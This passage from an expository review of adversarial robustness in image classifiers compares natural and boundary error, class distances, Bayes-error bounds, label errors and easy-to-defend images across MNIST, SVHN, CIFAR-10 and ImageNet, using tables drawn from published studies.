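The networks that named digits were more robust even though the images were of the same kind, so the task affects vulnerability. The images also affect it, since networks that named digits in blended pictures scored only about half as high as those trained on plain MNIST.

That second comparison is better evidence that difficulty and vulnerability can be separated. After training, the networks had about the same clean accuracy on blended digits as on plain ones, but the blended digits were much easier to attack. Because clean accuracy was about equal, the raw accuracy curves show this difference without any correction.

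Lower contrast may be part of the reason. Averaging a white digit with a photograph halves the contrast between the digit and its background, so a fixed attack budget becomes twice as large relative to that contrast. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) tested contrast separately and found that halving it made MNIST hardly any harder to classify but much more vulnerable to attack. A network trained on ordinary digits had a clean accuracy of 98.3%, and one trained on digits with half the contrast had 98.0%. Under attack with a budget of 2/255, the low-contrast network was about 7 or 8 points less accurate than networks trained at higher contrast. With a one-step attack of 16/255, the gap reached 33 points.

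Pan and Zufelt also changed the size of the images. Undefended networks trained on smaller versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, nearly always withstood attacks better. Enlarging a digit gives the attacker more pixels to change without giving the network any new information. On CIFAR-100, though, the original 32 by 32 pixels worked better than 16 by 16 or 64 by 64. Pan and Zufelt think shrinking those images removed details the network needed to tell 100 classes apart.

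The same ε can be a large change on one dataset and a small change on another, so using it for both can bias a comparison between them, even when their natural errors are equal.

### Natural error plus boundary error

The alternative to dividing by clean accuracy is subtraction. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the TRADES defence, start from the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. They split it exactly:

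robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its prediction changes. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so it also equals the adversarial risk defined by Suggala and colleagues whenever the allowed perturbations do not change the true label.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split between natural and boundary error with points on a line from 0 to 1. They cut the line into segments of length ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that has learned every segment makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any point into the next segment, so the boundary error is 100%. A classifier that has learned nothing and always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower.

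In this example, both figures depend on the data as well as the classifier. The perfect classifier has a boundary error of 100% because the segments are so narrow that a change of ε alters the true label.

TRADES training also treats ordinary mistakes and vulnerability to attack separately. One term in its loss penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The other penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an original image and on an altered copy. Because this second term doesn't use the label, it makes wrong answers more stable as well as right ones.

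Yang and colleagues trained networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 by the same methods and attacked them with the same budget of 0.031, so their results can show whether networks also lose less accuracy to attack on the easier dataset. The errors below are calculated from the accuracies they report. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which helps the network do well on new images.

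| Training | Natural error, SVHN | Natural error, CIFAR-10 | Boundary error, SVHN | Boundary error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 4.2% | 6.2% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Attacked images | 8.3% | 16.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Attacked images, with dropout | 7.0% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 8.2% | 15.5% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| TRADES, with dropout | 6.5% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 32.4% |

In every row, networks make fewer natural errors and fewer boundary errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but the proportional difference is much larger for natural errors. With TRADES and dropout, networks make fewer than half as many natural errors on SVHN, while their boundary error is only about 7% lower. Robust accuracy is 63.2% on SVHN and 52.3% on CIFAR-10, and natural errors account for 8.8 points of the 10.9-point gap. Across the eight defended settings that Yang and colleagues tried on both datasets,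 natural errors account for 53% to 88% of the gap.

Most of the gap in robust accuracy between the two datasets is there before the attack starts, so robust accuracy alone overstates how much easier CIFAR-10 networks are to attack. The boundary errors may be somewhat too low on both datasets, since a stronger attack would find some mistakes that ten attack steps miss, but the natural errors would stay the same.

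Subtracting accuracy under attack from clean accuracy puts the more accurate network at a disadvantage, as in the comparison of ResNet-50 with AlexNet. Under attack, TRADES with dropout loses 32.3% of its correct answers on SVHN and 38.2% on CIFAR-10. The gap between the datasets is wider than it was for boundary error, and the loss is again smaller on SVHN.

Natural error and boundary error can also move in opposite directions within one dataset. Adding dropout to training on attacked CIFAR-10 images lowered the natural error by 1.7 points and raised the boundary error by 2.1. Robust accuracy only fell from 43.5% to 43.1%, so neither change would have been visible from robust accuracy alone.

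### Distances between classes

Some errors might be unavoidable for any classifier. If a picture of a cat were almost identical to a picture of a dog, an attacker could turn one into the other, and no network could be both accurate and robust on the pair. Yang and colleagues checked for such pairs by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

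| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest two training images of different classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two were identical copies with different labels, and the third was very noisy.

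Every distance is more than twice the budget, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. An image that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label can't change. For SVHN r is 0.047 and for CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, both above the budget of 0.031.

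*OCCAM* (2024) found similar gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The gaps also appeared when it compared images by the features that three trained networks extract, rather than by their pixels.

But the proof assumes that the classifier has every possible image of each class to compare against. A real nearest-neighbour classifier has only its stored examples. Giving each image the label of the closest other image by Euclidean distance is right about 97% of the time on MNIST but only about 35% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how this can happen. An image may be far from every image of another class but even further from the other images of its own class.

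Class distances are thus a poor measure of either dataset difficulty or vulnerability to attack. The minimum distance between classes in SVHN is less than half that in CIFAR-10, yet SVHN networks make fewer natural errors and lose less accuracy to attack. The minimum distance depends on a single pair of images, and a difference in one pixel has little to do with what the pictures show. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) also found it a poor guide to training. CIFAR-10 networks were most accurate when trained with changes less than a fifth as large as the theory suggested.

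Yang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor generalisation, meaning that what a network learns from its training images doesn't carry over to new ones. After training on attacked CIFAR-10 images, a network had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The natural error rose from 0.2% to 16.5%, and the boundary error from 6.4% to 40.0%. Almost all the errors of both kinds came from this failure to generalise, which suggests that they depend more on the amount of training data and the method than on any overlap between classes.

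### When one sample is another's adversarial example

If the attack budget is large enough, no classifier can avoid every error. Kim, Parviainen and Malde give an example in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*. The point (1, 1) belongs to class A and the point (2, 1) to class B. If the attacker may move a point by a distance of 1, moving (1, 1) to (2, 1) is a valid attack. A classifier that correctly labels (2, 1) as B therefore fails the robustness test at (1, 1), while one that labels it as A to pass the test makes a natural error.

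The usual score penalises the classifier either way, a problem that Suggala and colleagues also tried to solve.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by restricting the attacker further. An altered point must be within ε of its starting sample and closer to that sample than to any other in the dataset. The attacker can no longer reach (2, 1) from (1, 1), and a classifier can score 100% on both accuracy and robustness. When ε is less than half the distance between the two closest samples, this score equals ordinary robust accuracy. An earlier version of the measure was called "genuine adversarial accuracy".

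Yang and colleagues' measurements show that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too far apart for such conflicts at the usual budgets. But Kunhardt and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.3, and the closest CIFAR-10 pair is 0.212 apart, so at the largest budget either image is a valid attack on the other. The closest MNIST pair is 0.737 apart, too far for this to happen. These conflicts could contribute to CIFAR-10's lower scores, but probably not much, because its networks had already lost most of their accuracy at far smaller budgets.

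Kim and colleagues reply to Yang and colleagues that small budgets test robustness only very close to each sample, and that an attacker may use larger changes that people still accept. Their own score allows any budget. But they prove that, for very large budgets, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets the best possible score on the training data, and that any other classifier with that score can differ from it only on the borderlines between samples. On CIFAR-10, a network would therefore score better by agreeing with a method that misclassifies about two thirds of new images.

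### Images with more than one possible label

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given source of images. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that might show a cat or the back of a dog. If 70% of such images are cats, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error averages this unavoidable error over all images, so it is in theory the closest thing to a pure measure of dataset difficulty.

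Zhang and Sun (2024) extended the idea to attacks in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. A robust classifier has to give an image and every picture within ε of it the same label, but some pictures near the border between two classes would then need two labels. The requirement blurs the classes into each other and raises the Bayes error, the lowest error possible. On two artificial datasets of points on a plane, setting ε to 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.5% to 9.2% and from 5.4% to 9.7%. Blurring affected the second dataset more because it had sharper changes between its classes.

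Their strictest definition allows a classifier to be robust at an image only if the image's label is completely certain, because otherwise any answer would be wrong for some pictures that look exactly the same. The 70% cat image adds 0.3 to the Bayes error but counts as a complete failure of robustness under this definition.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% with a budget of 2/255. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023. If the bound were right, certified defences would already be near their limit, and most of the remaining robust error would come from the data.

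Later results make the bound hard to believe. It applies to any classifier, however it is tested, so it should also limit the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. In April 2026, the top network there had a robust accuracy of 73.71% with a budget of 8/255, four times the bound's 2/255. That accuracy was measured with attacks, so the true figure could be lower, but it would have to be more than six points lower to satisfy the bound for 2/255, and the bound for 8/255 would be lower still.

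The estimates of ordinary Bayes error have a similar problem. Zhang and Sun put it between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has a natural error rate of only 0.5%. One likely reason is that people disagree about some of the images, while the test set gives each image one fixed label that a network can learn to predict. Zhang and Sun note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, they did not agree on a single label for over a third of the images.

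The bound on robust accuracy also depends on an estimate of how densely each class fills the space of images. The estimate places a small bump of probability around every known image and adds up the bumps. This works well in two dimensions, but CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and a few thousand examples per class leave almost all of that space empty. If the bumps are too wide, the classes seem to overlap when they don't.

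Zhang and Sun answer the opposing argument from class distances by saying that photographs always lose some information, so some overlap between classes must exist. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues likewise accept that their measurements cover only the images in these datasets and can't prove that every possible image is a safe distance from other classes.

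### Wrong labels

Wrong labels also add to the natural errors, though the network isn't at fault.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. They used trained networks to flag images whose labels looked doubtful, then showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

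| Dataset | Flagged by the method | Wrong labels | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the images that the method didn't flag. In their later recheck, Volkov and colleagues found about twice as many on ImageNet. SVHN was not among the ten datasets.

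Labels described as "wrong" also have several different problems. Most of the five people agreed on another label for only 18 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images. They reached no majority on 32, and for the other four most thought that neither the given label nor the suggested one fitted. Such ambiguous pictures are hard images rather than simple clerical errors.

The effect of wrong labels on a robustness score depends on how many natural errors the network makes. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network makes about 50, so the 54 wrong labels could account for most of them. The top defended network makes 632, and wrong labels can account for at most 9% of those. An ImageNet network with 86% clean accuracy makes about 7,000, and the 2,916 wrong ImageNet labels could account for up to 42% of them.

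Excluding natural errors removes part of this problem. If the network gives the true answer but the label is wrong, attack success rate excludes the image, while robust accuracy counts it as an error. But if the network has learned to repeat the wrong label, both scores treat its answer as correct, and an attack that changes the answer to the true one counts as a success. Such answers may be especially easy to change, as they were in Jung and Szyller's experiment with planted labels.

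Larger networks repeat wrong labels more often than smaller ones, according to Northcutt and colleagues. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, NASNet agreed with the original labels more often than the smaller ResNet-18 but with the corrected labels less often. Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the overall ranking of networks on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. However, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

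Northcutt and colleagues didn't attack any of these networks, so their results don't show how much wrong labels change a robustness ranking. Most of the effect should cancel out, because any two networks are tested on the same wrong labels. Still, entries 8 and 9 on the RobustBench leaderboard differ by 33 images, fewer than the number of CIFAR-10 test images with doubtful labels.

### Images that are easy to defend

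Averages over a dataset also hide large differences between its images. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, call an image "easy" if several networks classify it correctly, and "robust" if a network still does so after an attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 43% that three networks all classified correctly. From these they collected more than 15,000 robust images.

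They then compared a set of robust images with a set of non-robust ones. The figures below are for MobileNet, which was not one of the three networks they used to pick the easy images. The attack is projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.01, and the defence applies a random series of changes, such as blurring and compression, to each image before the network classifies it.

| | Non-robust images | Robust images |
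|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 0% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy under attack, with the defence | 4.4% | 60.0% |

MobileNet looks fairly robust on the robust images, but the attack made it misclassify every non-robust image it had classified correctly. Natural errors explain little of this difference, since MobileNet classified most of the non-robust images correctly before the attack. The defence adds only about four or five percentage points to MobileNet's accuracy on either set, even though it looks far better on the robust images.

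A small sample of ImageNet images could by chance contain many robust images, which would make a classifier look less vulnerable to attack than it is. Pestana and colleagues propose measuring how many robust images a test set contains. They trained a model to predict this because running the attacks on every image is slow.

Their results also support the objection that leaving out natural errors gives a weak network an easier test. The robust images were easier for MobileNet even without an attack, which suggests that images most networks get right also tend to be harder to attack.
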